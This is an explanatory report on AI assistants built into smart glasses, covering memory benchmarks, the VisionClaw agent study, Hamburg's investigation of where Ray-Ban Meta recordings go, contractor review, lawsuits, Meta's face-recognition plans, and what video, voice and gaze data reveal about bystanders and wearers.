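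The models tested could not process a week of video at once, so the researchers gave them a written record of it. One model describes each 30-second clip from its images and sound, and a language model then condenses the descriptions into hourly and daily summaries. To answer a question, the software searches the summaries for the right day, then the right hour, and retrieves the three clips whose descriptions match best. One person's week produces about 5,300 descriptions, which together form a searchable record of everyone in the house.

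In the first test, the system correctly answered about 36% of one participant's 500 questions, whether Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o or the researchers' own model wrote the descriptions. With descriptions that people had checked, the score rose to 45.5%. Many failures therefore began when the descriptions were written, because the search could not find what they left out. The score was 33.6% with descriptions based on images alone and 28.1% with those based on sound alone.

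The researchers also trained their model on the first day's video to recognise the housemates. If one housemate wore a blue shirt that day, the model might later mistake someone else in blue for that person. An assistant asked who used the scissors could therefore name the wrong housemate.

Scores have since improved. *Beyond the Timeline* (2026) lists 48.6% for GPT-5 and 65.6% for WorldMM, a memory system that uses GPT-5, so how a system organises its memory can matter as much as the model. *Egocentric Co-Pilot* (2026) argues that repeatedly processing a whole archive, as EgoLife's approach requires, does not suit glasses that must answer quickly and save power.

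An assistant with a long memory can also confuse similar events. *EgoProbe* (Pang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,366 questions about events between half a minute and nearly six days in the past. In one example, the wearer puts a phone in a hall cabinet before opening a parcel, and later leaves it on a kitchen counter and then a desk. A model asked where the phone was before the wearer opened the parcel has to choose the cabinet over the two later locations. Models often chose details from the wrong occasion, even when they correctly identified that the event had happened.

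*EgoMonth* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) extended the period to between 20 and 120 days, with 301 hours of video from 20 people. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the 12 models tested, averaged 71.8% across 14 types of question, compared with 94.2% for people who had watched the videos. The participants filmed with phones and action cameras, so glasses might give different results.

### Speaking without a question

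An assistant that speaks unprompted has to monitor the scene before it knows whether anything relevant will happen. StreamGaze tests this by repeatedly asking a model, as the video plays, whether a particular object has appeared or whether the wearer is looking at it. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 75.1% on objects that appeared away from the wearer's gaze, close to the human score of 78.0%, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored 57.3%. A smaller open model, InternVL3.5-8B, raised far too many false alarms.

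These are simple alerts for an object chosen in advance. HoloAssist's instructors also had to judge whether a mistake was serious enough to mention.

Across all ten StreamGaze tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest score of any model, 59.8%, against 82.7% for people. Claude Opus 4 had scored 39.9% and Opus 4.6 had scored 52.4%, so Opus 4.8 narrowed the gap between Opus 4 and people by almost half. But GPT-5.4 scored 49.5%, lower than the older GPT-4o, which scored 53.5%. The closed models received only 16 frames per question, so their scores may understate what they could do with continuous video.

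### VisionClaw in the laboratory and in daily life

Benchmarks score answers to prepared questions, while *VisionClaw* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a working assistant built from Ray-Ban Meta glasses, Google's Gemini Live and OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can use email, calendars and web browsers. The assistant sends sound and about one compressed image a second to Gemini. The wearer can look at a product and ask the assistant to add it to a shopping basket.

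Twelve people tried VisionClaw on four tasks: saving the details of a receipt, drafting an email about a printed paper, looking up a book and controlling a light. They also did the tasks with glasses that could answer questions but not act, and with a phone agent that had no camera. VisionClaw was 13% to 37% faster. The difference was statistically significant only against the glasses that could not act, and only for the email and the light, so the study does not establish that VisionClaw is faster than a phone agent.

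VisionClaw completed 85.4% of the tasks, compared with 89.6% for the phone agent and 97.9% for the glasses that left the final steps to the user. With so few participants, these differences were not significant. The success rate was lowest for receipts, at 58%, mainly because the system misread small print.

Four of the researchers then used VisionClaw in their daily lives, making 555 requests over a combined 55 days of use. They asked about an unfamiliar yogurt, found out how to open a jammed rice cooker and saved a hotel's Wi-Fi password by looking at a welcome sheet. Only 39% of the requests used the camera. Once, a researcher realised partway through a conversation that it was worth keeping and told the assistant to save it, which worked because the microphone was already on. The other person in such a conversation has no chance to object before the recording starts.

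The researchers were testing their own system, so their enthusiasm is weak evidence of how other people would use it. Even they did not trust it to make purchases or send important emails without checking. The median response took 12.2 seconds, which is acceptable for a shopping list but too slow for a repair in which an instructor would step in within five seconds.

### Blind users, technicians and learners

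Yuan and colleagues list accessibility, learning and industrial support among the main uses of smart glasses. A blind person could have a letter read aloud while holding it in both hands, a learner could hear about a mistake before building on it, and a technician could check a diagram without putting down a tool.

None of the experiments above measured these benefits directly. VisionClaw reports no results for blind users, but its difficulty with receipts would matter more to them. Someone who cannot read a medicine label can't check the assistant's answer against the print, as a sighted person could. Gaze tracking could also suit blind users poorly, since its calibration usually requires the wearer to look at a series of targets. Holding up the object or pointing at it would work for more people.

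*From Seeing to Acting* (Zhang, Chen and Liu, 2026) credits Google Glass Enterprise Edition 2 with showing that hands-free documentation and step-by-step guidance were useful to technicians at work. HoloAssist's tasks included work on a circuit breaker and a laser scanner, but every participant had a human instructor, so the recordings can't be used to measure how much faster or better people worked because of the guidance, or whether they could repeat the task alone later. *From Seeing to Acting* also warns that a model can be accurate on one part of a job without the whole system being useful, because a correct answer may arrive too late.

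### How much data three tasks need

*Data minimisation* means collecting and keeping only the data that a task needs. The table applies it to three requests.

| Task | Streams | Stored history |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a label | The spoken question and one sharp colour image | None after the answer |
| Guiding a repair | Colour video, speech and probably hand pose | The steps so far, until the job ends |
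| Finding lost keys | Colour images through the day, and head pose or a room map to locate the place | The last known place of the keys |

Reading a label requires the least data. VisionClaw's trouble with receipts suggests that one detailed photograph would be more useful than a stream of compressed images, and it would also record less of the room. If several labels are in view, a few seconds of video can show which one the wearer is pointing at. The software could then crop the picture to that label and leave out anyone behind it.

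An assistant guiding a repair needs continuous video, but only for a short time. HoloAssist's 2,221 sessions lasted four and a half minutes on average, and its mistake detector took only the current step as input. Gaze and head pose helped so little in those tests that a designer would need better evidence to justify collecting them. The assistant could keep a list of completed steps and delete the video of them.

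Lost keys are the hardest case because people do not know in advance what they will lose, so an assistant that can find any object has to record almost everything. If the wearer lists a few objects beforehand, the software can store one location for each and overwrite it whenever the object moves. This would also prevent the mix-ups that EgoProbe found, since there would be no older locations to confuse with the latest one. The camera would still have to film often enough to catch the wearer putting the keys down, so it would still film bystanders, but the software would not need to keep the footage.

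Those bystanders' faces are mostly irrelevant to the search. Chen and colleagues blurred or masked faces before writing their questions, which include where an object was last seen, and people still answered 95.1% of all the questions correctly. Faces matter if the wearer also wants to know who moved the keys, which would require a record of what the flatmates did. A Bluetooth tag on the key ring would find the keys without filming anyone, but few people would tag everyday items such as scissors.

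## Where recordings go after they leave the device

After an assistant has read a label aloud, it no longer needs the question or the picture, but copies of both, and of the answer, can remain in several places. Suppose the woman in the shared kitchen is wearing Ray-Ban Metas, holds up her jar and says, "Hey Meta, what is this?" The table shows where her question goes in Meta's system.

| Place | What it can hold | How long | Who can see or hear it |
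|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses | Photos, videos and sound | Unknown, because investigators could not read the memory chip | The wearer |
| Phone and app | Saved photos and videos, a log of commands and replies | Photos and videos until the wearer deletes them | The wearer and anyone who can unlock the phone |
| Meta's servers | The question, the picture and the reply | Depends on the country and the wearer's settings | The wearer and Meta |
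| Reviewers' screens | A selection of what users have shared with Meta | Unknown | Meta's reviewers and contractors |
| Training data and models | Whatever Meta selects from users' interactions | Possibly for good | Meta, and occasionally users, if a model reproduces it |

### How Hamburg's regulator examined the glasses

Much of the independent evidence about where recordings go comes from Hamburg's data protection authority, which is responsible for Meta's and Google's services in Germany. On 10 September 2026 it published a 53-page report on the Ray-Ban Metas. PPC Land's *Hamburg regulator finds Ray-Ban Meta glasses expose bystanders without consent* (2026) describes the report in detail. According to Nicolaus's *Datenschutzbehörde sieht bei Meta Smart Glasses Risiko für heimliche Aufnahmen* (2026), the authority mostly examined the first-generation Wayfarer model of 2023, but also examined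 the second generation.

The investigators used four methods:

- They took the glasses apart to examine the memory chip.
- They unpacked the Meta AI phone app and searched the files it had stored.
- They intercepted the traffic between the app and Meta's servers, using a Google Pixel 7 phone.
- In March and April 2026, they used Meta's own account tools to request the data the company held.

The first method failed because the chip had no accessible contacts and standard adapters could not read it, so the investigators could not find out what the glasses themselves retain.

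The investigators could read only part of the traffic they intercepted, because the app encrypts most of what it sends. They could decrypt one connection, which carried diagnostic data every time the app synced. This data included the phone's model, operating system version and a persistent identifier, which would let Meta recognise the same device from one day to the next.

Encryption stops whoever runs the café Wi-Fi from seeing the wearer's pictures, but it also prevented the regulator from checking which pictures and sounds left the phone. The data requests provided some of that information, but Meta decides what an export contains.

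### From the wake word to Meta's servers

In Hamburg's tests, "Hey Meta" started a recording almost only when the wearer said it. The investigators attribute this to how the five microphones are arranged. False activations were rare and came from similar-sounding words such as "metamorphosis". The software could usually detect the mistake and stop.

However, one American user alleges that his glasses recorded several of his conversations when he had not said the wake word, according to Law360's *Meta Glasses Record Convos Without Being Asked, Suit Says*. Hamburg's results make it less likely that the glasses routinely record conversations unprompted, but they can't rule out a fault in one man's pair or in a different version of the software.

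The wake word also controls only when recording starts, not whose voices the recording contains.

Meta's smart glasses can save recordings on the connected phone or send them through the phone to Meta for processing, as Thuringia's data protection authority explained in reply to a question about hospital use in TLfDI's *Anfrage zur datenschutzrechtlichen Zulässigkeit von Smart Glasses im Krankenhausdienst* (2026). Meta says that photos and videos stay on the user's device unless the user shares them with Meta or with others. But asking Meta AI about a scene shares it with Meta, so someone who never posts a photograph can still send the company dozens of pictures a day, and may not think of it as sharing.

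### What the logs keep, and what deletion misses

A model on the servers uses the picture and the question to write an answer, which the glasses read aloud. Hamburg's investigators found an interaction log that records the time of every voice command and each stage of handling it, from "LISTENING" to "INACTIVE". The log also contains the text of the assistant's answer.

That field can also hold information about people other than the wearer. If the assistant answered that the jar held cumin and stood next to a box of epilepsy tablets with a name on it, the log would contain a sentence about the absent flatmate's health, and that sentence would remain after the picture was deleted.

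Meta also stores what people say while using the voice services on its AI glasses. The company's *AI Glasses Voice Privacy Notice* (2025), which applies in the United States, calls this speech "voice interactions". Meta keeps it in a "voice activity log", according to *Manage your voice activity log for AI glasses*.

The contents of that log depend on the country. In India, Meta stores written transcripts unless users turn this off, and stores sound recordings only if users agree. In April 2025, Meta told American users that they could no longer turn off the storage of voice recordings, which it would keep for up to a year unless they deleted them.

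When Hamburg's investigators tested the app in autumn 2025, users could not delete all their conversations with Meta AI at once. An update in spring 2026 added a button for this, but it does not clear the voice activity log, which holds the same questions and is in a different menu. If wearers withdraw consent to voice storage, new recordings are no longer saved, but the old ones remain. The setting that stops voice storage is several levels down under "Device Settings", and the "Data & Privacy" menu only lets wearers export their data.

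PPC Land reports that the authority treats the two separate logs as a failure of transparency and control. A patient wearer can at least work through the menus, but the cook has no account where he could look for recordings of his voice, and he may not know that he was recorded.

### The reviewers in Nairobi

Meta uses both people and software to improve its products. Its voice log help page describes trained reviewers who check, for instance, whether the glasses took a photo when the wearer asked for one. This example gives little idea of what video reviewers have reported seeing.

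In February 2026 the Swedish newspapers *Svenska Dagbladet* and *Göteborgs-Posten* published accounts from workers at Sama, the Nairobi subcontractor whose employees labelled clips from customers' glasses. *Smart Glasses and Privacy* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Barnes & Thornburg, summarises the reporting and a lawsuit that followed. In one incident from the lawsuit, a man put his glasses on a bedside table and left the room. His partner came in and changed her clothes, unaware that the glasses were still recording. The footage went to Kenya for labelling.

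Meta replied that it sometimes uses contractors to review what people share with Meta AI, and that it filters this material and reduces identifying information. It also passed on a statement in which Sama said it knew of no workflow where staff reviewed sexual content or where faces stayed "consistently unblurred". According to Stephenson Harwood's *Eyes Wide Open*, Meta maintains that its privacy notice discloses that human review is possible.

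The two sides agree that contractors watch some of the footage, but disagree about what it shows and whether customers understood that contractors could watch it. The evidence for intimate footage is the testimony of several workers, which outsiders cannot check against the clips. Sama denies that faces are *consistently* unblurred, which leaves open that they are sometimes visible. Automatic blurring that fails on a few clips would fit both accounts.

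Even by Meta's account, the protection depends on what the wearer chooses. The woman in the bedroom had no say in whether anyone shared the video, and she would not have learned from a privacy notice addressed to the buyer that the glasses were on.

### Training

Reviewers' labels and the wearer's conversations with the assistant can both help train later models. Since 27 May 2025, Meta has used European users' interactions with Meta AI for training unless they object. It calls this material "Flywheel data" internally. In a 2025 survey cited by PPC Land, only 7% of Meta's German users wanted the company to train AI on their data, so many of those who haven't objected probably didn't make a deliberate choice.

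People who appear in someone else's recordings can also object, but the Hamburg authority found that their procedure is considerably more cumbersome than the wearer's and does not apply to data Meta has already used. Reuter (2026) reports in *Datenschutzbehörde warnt vor erheblichen Risiken* that the authority also concluded that Meta generally lacks a legal basis for this training.

Training on a recording is harder to undo than storing it, because deleting a log entry does not change a model that has already learned from it. The Hamburg report cites a 2024 opinion by the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators. The Board found that personal data can become embedded in a model and that people can sometimes extract it. Models are more likely to reproduce text that appears many times in their training data than a single remark from a kitchen, so the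 risk to any one bystander is probably small, but the bystander has no practical way to check.

Meta confirmed in October 2025 that from December it would also use conversations with Meta AI to personalise advertising.

### *Bartone v. Meta*

On 4 March 2026, soon after the Swedish articles, Gina Bartone of New Jersey and Mateo Canu of California sued Meta and Luxottica of America in a federal court in northern California. They argued that advertising slogans such as "designed for privacy, controlled by you" gave buyers a false sense of control, because the companies had not made it clear enough that recordings could go to the cloud and that people could watch them.

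The plaintiffs' claims include false advertising, fraud, breach of contract and unjust enrichment. They asked to represent everyone who had bought the glasses in the United States, and they want damages and a court order that could change how the companies market and operate the product.

The central dispute is whether a disclosure in the terms of service can correct the impression an advertisement creates. Meta points to its policies, while the plaintiffs argue that ordinary buyers never understood them. Barnes & Thornburg notes that both could be right, because a company may believe it has disclosed enough while a customer still reasonably believes the product is private.

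That argument works for buyers but poorly fits the woman in the bedroom, who may never have seen the advertisements or bought anything. An amended class action of 31 August, which appears to continue *Bartone*, addresses this by adding people whom the glasses allegedly recorded but who never owned a pair, according to The News International's *Meta glasses lawsuit now covers people who never wore them* (2026). Dozens of consumers have joined and accuse Meta of secretly storing private videos to train its models, Law360's *Meta AI Glasses Privacy Suit Expands To Add Bystander Class* reports.

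Other cases have followed. MediaPost's *Lawsuits Mount Over Meta's Smart Glasses* (2026) describes suits by users who say that reviewers abroad saw intimate footage of them. *New Meta smart glasses class action could test where privacy claims land* (Sellers, 2026) describes a 230-page class action that combines wiretapping claims with claims that the product is defective. Neither type of claim necessarily requires the person to have believed an advertisement, so both could be more useful to bystanders.

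No court appears to have ruled on whether the allegations in *Bartone* are true. In October, Law360's *Meta Smart Glasses Suit Will Test Privacy Law For Bystanders* described a consolidated suit in which the bystander class was still a proposal. A judge would have to approve the class before the case could proceed on behalf of everyone in it.

### How Google's and Apple's terms compare

The table compares Meta's terms with Google's privacy notice for its Gemini apps, as it stood in late 2025, and with Apple's 2024 description of Private Cloud Compute. Apple uses Private Cloud Compute servers for AI requests that are too demanding for its own devices, including the Vision Pro. Google and Apple may have changed their terms since, and Google's notice predates its new glasses.

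| | Meta | Google | Apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored by default | Transcripts, and in the United States voice recordings for up to a year | Conversations, for 18 months | Nothing once the server has answered |
| Human review | Yes, including by contractors | Yes, including by contractors | No |
| Training | Yes, though EU users can object | Yes, from saved conversations, but from sound and live video only with permission | No |

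If a reviewer had seen a conversation, Google kept it for up to three years, separately from the user's account, even after the user deleted the original. Switching off saved activity shortened storage to 72 hours. The face redaction on the new glasses adds a protection that Meta's terms do not promise. If it works as Google describes, anyone who later reviews a picture sent to Gemini should see the redacted version, but other identifying details, such as the name on a box of tablets, would still be visible.

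Apple makes the strongest promise of the three, and outside researchers can test it because Apple lets them inspect the software that runs on its servers. Hamburg's investigators could not test Meta's promise this way. But Apple's promise covers only its own processing. If the user agrees to pass a request on to ChatGPT, the request leaves Apple's servers and different terms apply.

### Other apps, the public and the police

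Other developers can also receive data from Meta's glasses. VisionClaw, for example, sends sound and pictures from the glasses to Google, and its agent can copy information from them into an email or a calendar. If a bystander recognised the glasses and looked up Meta's privacy policy, it would not cover everything that happens to the recording.

Sometimes the wearer publishes the recording, which stricter rules on review or training would not prevent. Barnes & Thornburg recount that in January 2026 the BBC found dozens of male influencers who had used Meta's glasses to secretly film women for TikTok and Instagram. One man started a conversation with Dilara, 21, on her lunch break and filmed it. His video included her phone number and had 1.3 million views, and strangers flooded her with calls and messages.

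There is less evidence about police access to recordings. *Seeing the Evidence* (Panta, Alsmadi and Baggili, 2026) presents a forensic method for examining Ray-Ban Metas and the Meta AI app. The researchers consider the glasses increasingly relevant to civil and criminal investigations, and note that existing forensic tools do not support them. Their work shows that investigators are interested in the data, but not how often police obtain it.

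The logs that Hamburg found are time-stamped lists of questions and answers. Police might want them because they could help show what the wearer was looking at on a particular evening and, if she asked about the people around her, who was there. This could support either an alibi or an accusation. Police who can unlock the phone may find some of this information without asking Meta, so deleting the copies on the company's servers would not necessarily keep it from them.

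## What cameras and microphones reveal about bystanders and wearers

Software may be able to identify the cook from his face or voice, and anyone can read his name on an envelope, though a picture of him on one of Meta's servers does not by itself reveal who he is. First-person video also reveals a good deal about the wearer, even though she never appears in it.

### From a face in the picture to a name

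Face recognition usually takes four steps:

1. A neural network searches the image for faces and marks where each one is.
2. Software crops and straightens each face, and another network turns it into an *embedding*, a list of numbers. Its training makes the lists similar for two pictures of the same person and different for two people.
3. The software compares the new embedding with every embedding in a *gallery*, a collection of stored faces, usually with names. It gives each pair a score for similarity.
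4. If the best score is above a chosen threshold, the software reports that person's name. Otherwise it reports no match.

A common score for two embeddings *a* and *b* is the cosine of the angle between them:

*s* = *a* · *b* / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

The cosine similarity of two lists of numbers equals 1 when they point in exactly the same direction. With a higher threshold for a match, the system gives fewer strangers a wrong name but misses more people who are in the gallery, especially in dim light or when they look away.

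Errors become more common as the gallery grows, because every extra face is another chance of a false match. Suppose a stranger is not in the gallery, and each comparison has a probability *f* of producing a false match. If the comparisons are independent, the probability of at least one false match in a gallery of *N* faces is

1 − (1 − *f*)*ᴺ*

The table is based on an assumed *f* of one in a million, chosen only for illustration, and on the assumption that the wearer passes 100 strangers a day.

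| Faces in the gallery | Chance of a false match for each stranger | Strangers falsely matched in a day |
|---|---|---|
| 200 (the wearer's contacts) | 0.02% | 0.02, or one every 50 days |
| 10,000 | 1% | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 63 |
| 10,000,000 | 99.995% | Practically all 100 |

With ten million faces, the threshold would have to cut false matches to one in a billion comparisons to bring the chance of any false match back down to 1%. Real comparisons also aren't fully independent, since siblings look more alike than strangers do.

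Software can detect a face without identifying the person. PPC Land reports that Hamburg's investigators found Meta's software detects faces so that it can cover them with a masking circle before storing some images locally. This masking requires only detection, as does finding the faces that Google's glasses redact.

Software can also recognise a face without having a name for it. It can store an embedding of the cook's face under a number, match it again on Friday, and build up a history of his visits. If the wearer later types in his name, the whole history is linked to it.

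### I-XRAY

In 2024, two Harvard students used Ray-Ban Metas and PimEyes, a search engine that looks for a given face across the web, to identify strangers in Boston in a project called I-XRAY (MacRumors, 2026). Meta had left face recognition out of the first Ray-Ban Metas, citing ethical concerns, according to Help Net Security's *Smart glasses are back, privacy issues included*. Wearers could still identify people by sending the pictures to another company's service.

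I-XRAY took some technical skill and deliberate planning. Meta's own plans have caused more alarm because a feature built into the glasses would require neither.

### Meta's Name Tag

Meta shut down Facebook's face recognition system in 2021 and deleted more than a billion faceprints (face embeddings), according to Digital Trends. It also paid $650 million to settle a lawsuit over the system under Illinois's biometric privacy law.

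On 13 February 2026, the New York Times reported that Meta might release Name Tag that year, with the assistant giving information about people it recognised. MacRumors describes two groups it might recognise: people the wearer already knows through a Meta platform, and strangers with a public account on a service such as Instagram. Name Tag would reportedly not let wearers look up just anyone. Meta said it was "still thinking through options".

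An internal memo made the plan more controversial. The memo, which Carey (2026) dates to May 2025 in *Meta Reportedly Eyeing Facial Recognition for Smart Glasses*, proposed launching in a "dynamic political environment", when groups likely to attack Meta would be busy with other concerns.

On 4 June, WIRED reported that much of the software was already in the Meta AI app, which was on more than 50 million phones. The Next Web's *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (2026) summarises the findings. Meta had begun adding the code in January. Three models detected faces, cropped them and turned them into embeddings, which the app would compare with a database on the phone. If it found a match, the wearer would get a "Person recognised" alert.

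The app would also crop, index and store the faces it could not match. Kaspersky's *Meta vs. privacy* says the folder for these faces was labelled "Pending". The app could therefore have stored the faces of people on the bus with the woman with the jar, even if it could not identify them.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, examined the app's code without running it and confirmed that it contained the face-recognition software. Each faceprint consisted of 2,048 numbers. Another researcher connected a phone to a computer and added a face to the database by hand, and the glasses recognised that face when it came into view. Ordinary customers could not switch the system on, and these findings do not show that Meta had used it to identify bystanders.

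Before WIRED published its report, Andy Stone, Meta's vice president of communications, wrote that "the feature does not exist". The day after publication, Meta released an update that removed nearly all of the code, including the folder for unrecognised faces. Stone then called the feature "purely exploratory". Meta would not say whether it had already created a database of face profiles, and according to EFF, it would not tell WIRED whether it planned to bring Name Tag back.

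WIRED later obtained a licence agreement between Meta and Rank One Computing, which supplies face recognition to American police and military agencies. Kaspersky reports that the licence covers up to ten million profiles, the largest gallery in the table above. That is far more than anyone needs to recognise friends, though it does not prove that Meta planned a gallery of that size.

Hamburg's investigators found tables in the app's local database with names such as "face", "face_group" and "face_low_confidence_pair", which suggest software for recognising faces and grouping pictures of the same person. All the tables were empty, and the authority could not confirm that the glasses were identifying anyone. This indicates that the app had stored no faces in those tables when the investigators looked, but it does not show whether Meta's servers held a gallery of faces. PPC Land suggests that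 Hamburg and WIRED reached different results because they examined different versions of the software.

Meta almost certainly removed the code on 5 June. PPC Land dates the removal to late June, but The Next Web had already described it on 9 June.

In July, Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, confirmed that the company was still considering face recognition for its glasses. In August, the US patent office published a Meta patent on using face recognition to identify people and assemble video clips of them into a highlight reel of an evening, as Cox (2026) reports in *Meta Patents AI Glasses to Use Facial Recognition to Identify People*. Companies patent many things they never sell, so the patent is weak evidence that Meta will release such a product.

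In September, two parents and their children filed a proposed class action that accuses Meta of illegally collecting children's photos from Facebook and Instagram for the recognition software, according to The A.V. Club's *More parents sue Meta over how it treats their children*. Meta called the suit "without merit". In late October, Senators Ron Wyden and Edward Markey wrote to Meta about its glasses and asked for a reply by 25 November, according to Mangalam's *Senators send stern letter to Meta over privacy risks* (2026). As of early December, Meta has neither launched Name Tag nor ruled it out.

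### The arguments for and against recognition

Bosworth argued for facial recognition in his July interview, which Hutchinson (2026) covers in *Meta CTO confirms facial recognition in AI glasses*. He said that blind people most often ask to know who is in the room, meaning people they know, not a "global central database of faces". He also described a group of veterans with traumatic brain injuries who often struggle with memory and want to know who they are talking to and how they know that person.

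The argument extends to people with prosopagnosia, who can see a face clearly but can't tell whose it is. Most people recognise their friends without asking permission, and the glasses would give people with prosopagnosia the same ability. If the gallery contained only friends who had agreed to be included, the wearer would learn nothing that those friends wanted to hide.

This is Meta's account of what disabled people want, and the company has an interest in the answer. In June, Meta had not responded to WIRED's question about whether it was building Name Tag for blind users. But the need is plausible, and Hamburg's regulator accepts that a visually impaired wearer's interest in using the glasses could sometimes outweigh a bystander's objections. The regulator's opinion covers help with navigation, objects and social life, but does not approve face recognition.

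The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026), an American campaign group, opposes letting wearers identify the people around them and warns of stalking, harassment and the publication of people's private details. Wearers could identify people at protests, places of worship, support groups and medical clinics, where a name alone reveals something sensitive. EPIC believes this would destroy anonymity in public.

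Critics also worry about government surveillance. EPIC's *Senators Demand Answers on Meta’s Plans for Facial Recognition ‘Smart’ Glasses* (2026) reports that in March, Markey, Wyden and Senator Jeff Merkley wrote that instant identification could normalise mass surveillance while federal authorities were using similar tools to intimidate protesters. In April, more than 70 organisations led by the American Civil Liberties Union asked Meta to stop and publicly disown the plan. According to EPIC, their letter called it "a red line society must not cross".

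The two sides are partly arguing about different products. A stalker could use a gallery of every public Instagram account to find the name of a woman leaving a clinic, but could not do this with a gallery of 20 friends. The smaller gallery would also produce far fewer false matches.

Even with a small gallery, the software has to compute an embedding for every face it checks, including those of strangers, to find out whether the face belongs to a friend. It could delete the strangers' embeddings at once, but the code that WIRED found would have kept them. If wearers can add any photograph to the gallery, a man could also add his former partner and receive an alert whenever she is nearby. Software could prevent this by requiring her to confirm the entry on her own phone.

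A feature with all these limits would meet most of the need Bosworth described. Opponents doubt the limits would last. EFF points out that Meta gave up its earlier face recognition only after facing legal and financial consequences, and a software update could enlarge a gallery as easily as one removed Name Tag.

### Voices and overheard speech

Software can recognise voices in much the same way. It finds the parts of a recording that contain speech, turns them into an embedding, often called a voiceprint, and compares it with stored ones. Here too, false matches increase with the number of stored voiceprints.

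A microphone can record people without being pointed at them, so a voiceprint can identify someone the camera misses, such as a caller on speakerphone. Background noise, overlapping speech and the limited range of frequencies on many phone calls make a match less reliable.

Software can divide a recording into "speaker 1" and "speaker 2" without a gallery of known voices. A remark such as "Thanks, Tom" can then link a name to one of those labels.

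What people say can reveal more about them than the sound of their voices does. If the brother mentions his employer and the date of a hospital appointment, a transcript will include where he works and a clue to his health, even without voice matching. The girl's sums suggest roughly how old she is. If the assistant records her on several weekdays, the times of the recordings show when she is usually at home.

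People often overhear such things and forget most of them, but a transcript can be searched months later, and a language model can combine remarks that no listener would have connected. Someone who mentions a street on Monday, a dog on Wednesday and a week's holiday on Friday has given the software enough information to identify which house will be empty.

### Labels, screens and places

Whether a document is legible in a camera's images depends on the print size, the distance and the number of pixels. If Aria Gen 2's colour camera has about 4,000 evenly spaced pixels across its 133-degree view, it has about 30 pixels per degree. The table shows how tall different letters would appear in its images.

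| Text | Distance | Height in the image |
|---|---|---|
| 3 mm letters on a medicine box in the hand | 0.5 m | 10 pixels |
| 3 mm letters on a neighbour's laptop | 1 m | 5 pixels |
| 3 mm letters on a letter across the table | 2 m | 3 pixels |
| 2 cm letters on a poster or whiteboard | 2 m | 17 pixels |

If software needs about ten pixels to read a character reliably, it could read the medicine box and the whiteboard in this camera's images, but not the laptop or the letter. A lens with a narrower field of view would make text readable from further away with the same number of pixels, while blur and compression would reduce the distance.

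Text can identify people whose faces are hidden or absent, such as the flatmate named on the box of tablets. The Hamburg authority considers a bystander identifiable if a name badge or distinctive clothing is visible, or if the wearer tells Meta AI the bystander's name in conversation. For example, a wearer who asks "What should I get Tom for his birthday?" while looking at Tom gives the assistant his name without face recognition.

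Pictures can also reveal where they were taken after someone has removed the GPS coordinates from the file. A street sign or a shop name may be enough. Without either, a person or a model can narrow the search using the language on posters, the design of the buses and the view from a window. A recording of an ordinary day adds more clues, because the wearer probably wakes up at home.

### What first-person video reveals about the wearer

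The wearer's face is usually absent from her own video, which can give her a false sense of privacy. In *EgoPrivacy*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how much software could still find out about her. They used 5,625 clips from Ego-Exo4D, a collection that shows people's activities from their own viewpoint and from cameras around them. They added 4,000 clips of everyday life that 112 people recorded at home.

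The researchers set seven tasks. For gender, race and age, a model chose among two or three categories. Paid annotators supplied the correct answers by looking at the wearers in the outside footage, so these labels reflect how the wearers appeared to others. For the other four tasks, software turned each clip into an embedding and looked for the most similar one, aiming to find a clip from the same person, place or moment.

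The table gives the best accuracy on the Ego-Exo4D clips. The baseline for the first three tasks is the score from always choosing the most common category, and for the others it is random guessing. The dash marks a missing figure.

| Task | Baseline | Model without special training | Model trained for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 60.7% | 73.2% | 71.8% |
| Race | 54.2% | 65.4% | 72.0% |
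| Age group | 79.5% | 79.6% | 80.7% |
| Find another first-person clip by the same wearer | 0.6% | 4.9% | 81.3% |
| Find the wearer in outside footage | 0.6% | 7.3% | 50.3% |
| Find the same place | – | 28.6% | 89.2% |
| Find the same moment in outside footage | 0.1% | 2.0% | 15.4% |

The 80% accuracy for age is only slightly better than a program would achieve by ignoring the video and always giving the most common answer. The results for gender and race are clearer successes. The paper's abstract says that untrained models recovered identity and place at 70–80% accuracy, but its results show that they were poor at both. Someone would first have to train a model on labelled videos to do either well.

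These models are also old by the standards of late 2026, so newer ones may do better without training.

The identity results matter most to people who post videos anonymously. If a woman has a cooking channel under her own name and a second channel under a false one, matching first-person clips could connect the two. The search in the experiment was fairly small, though. A random guess was right 0.57% of the time, as expected with about 175 equally represented people. Across millions of accounts, false matches would become a serious problem, as they do in face recognition. Clips by the same wearer may also show the same room, so the software may sometimes have recognised the room instead of the person.

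The home videos tested whether the trained models worked on a different kind of footage. The models still found another clip by the same wearer 72.5% of the time and the wearer in outside footage 45.3% of the time. They did poorly at predicting gender, with a best score of 56.3%, while the best untrained model scored 73.7%.

Li and colleagues then tried using outside footage to improve the guesses about gender, race and age. The software searches for outside clips that seem to show the wearer, predicts the wearer's characteristics from those as well, and combines the predictions. This raised the best gender score from 73.2% to 79.5% and the best race score from 72.0% to 75.6%. The search could help even when it found the wrong person, because its first result showed someone of the wearer's gender 82% of the time, although it showed the actual wearer only half the time.

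The researchers examined which parts of the image most affected a model's predictions about the wearer. The wearer's hands were among them, so blurring every face in a video would not remove that clue.

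## What gaze tracking reveals

First-person video rarely shows the wearer's face, but eye-tracking cameras film part of it from a few centimetres away. The Vision Pro and Galaxy XR headsets have these cameras, as do research glasses such as Aria. Ray-Ban Metas do not, so gaze tracking currently puts far fewer people at risk than face recognition could. Most of the risk is to the wearer, but a record of her gaze also shows whom she looks at and for how long.

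### Eye images, gaze direction and pupil size

The iris, the coloured ring around the pupil, has a fine pattern that differs from person to person, so one sharp image of the eye may be enough to identify someone. The Vision Pro unlocks by checking the wearer's iris. According to Apple's *Optic ID & Privacy* (2025), the encrypted iris data never leaves the headset and apps receive only the result of the check. Lohr, Proulx and Komogortsev (2024) point out in *Establishing a Baseline for Gaze-driven Authentication Performance in VR* that some manufacturers tune their eye cameras to track gaze at low power, which can make the iris pattern illegible. Even then the wearer is not anonymous, because researchers have also recognised people from the area around the eye and from the way their gaze moves, as *Lensless Gaze Is Not Private by Default* (2026) notes.

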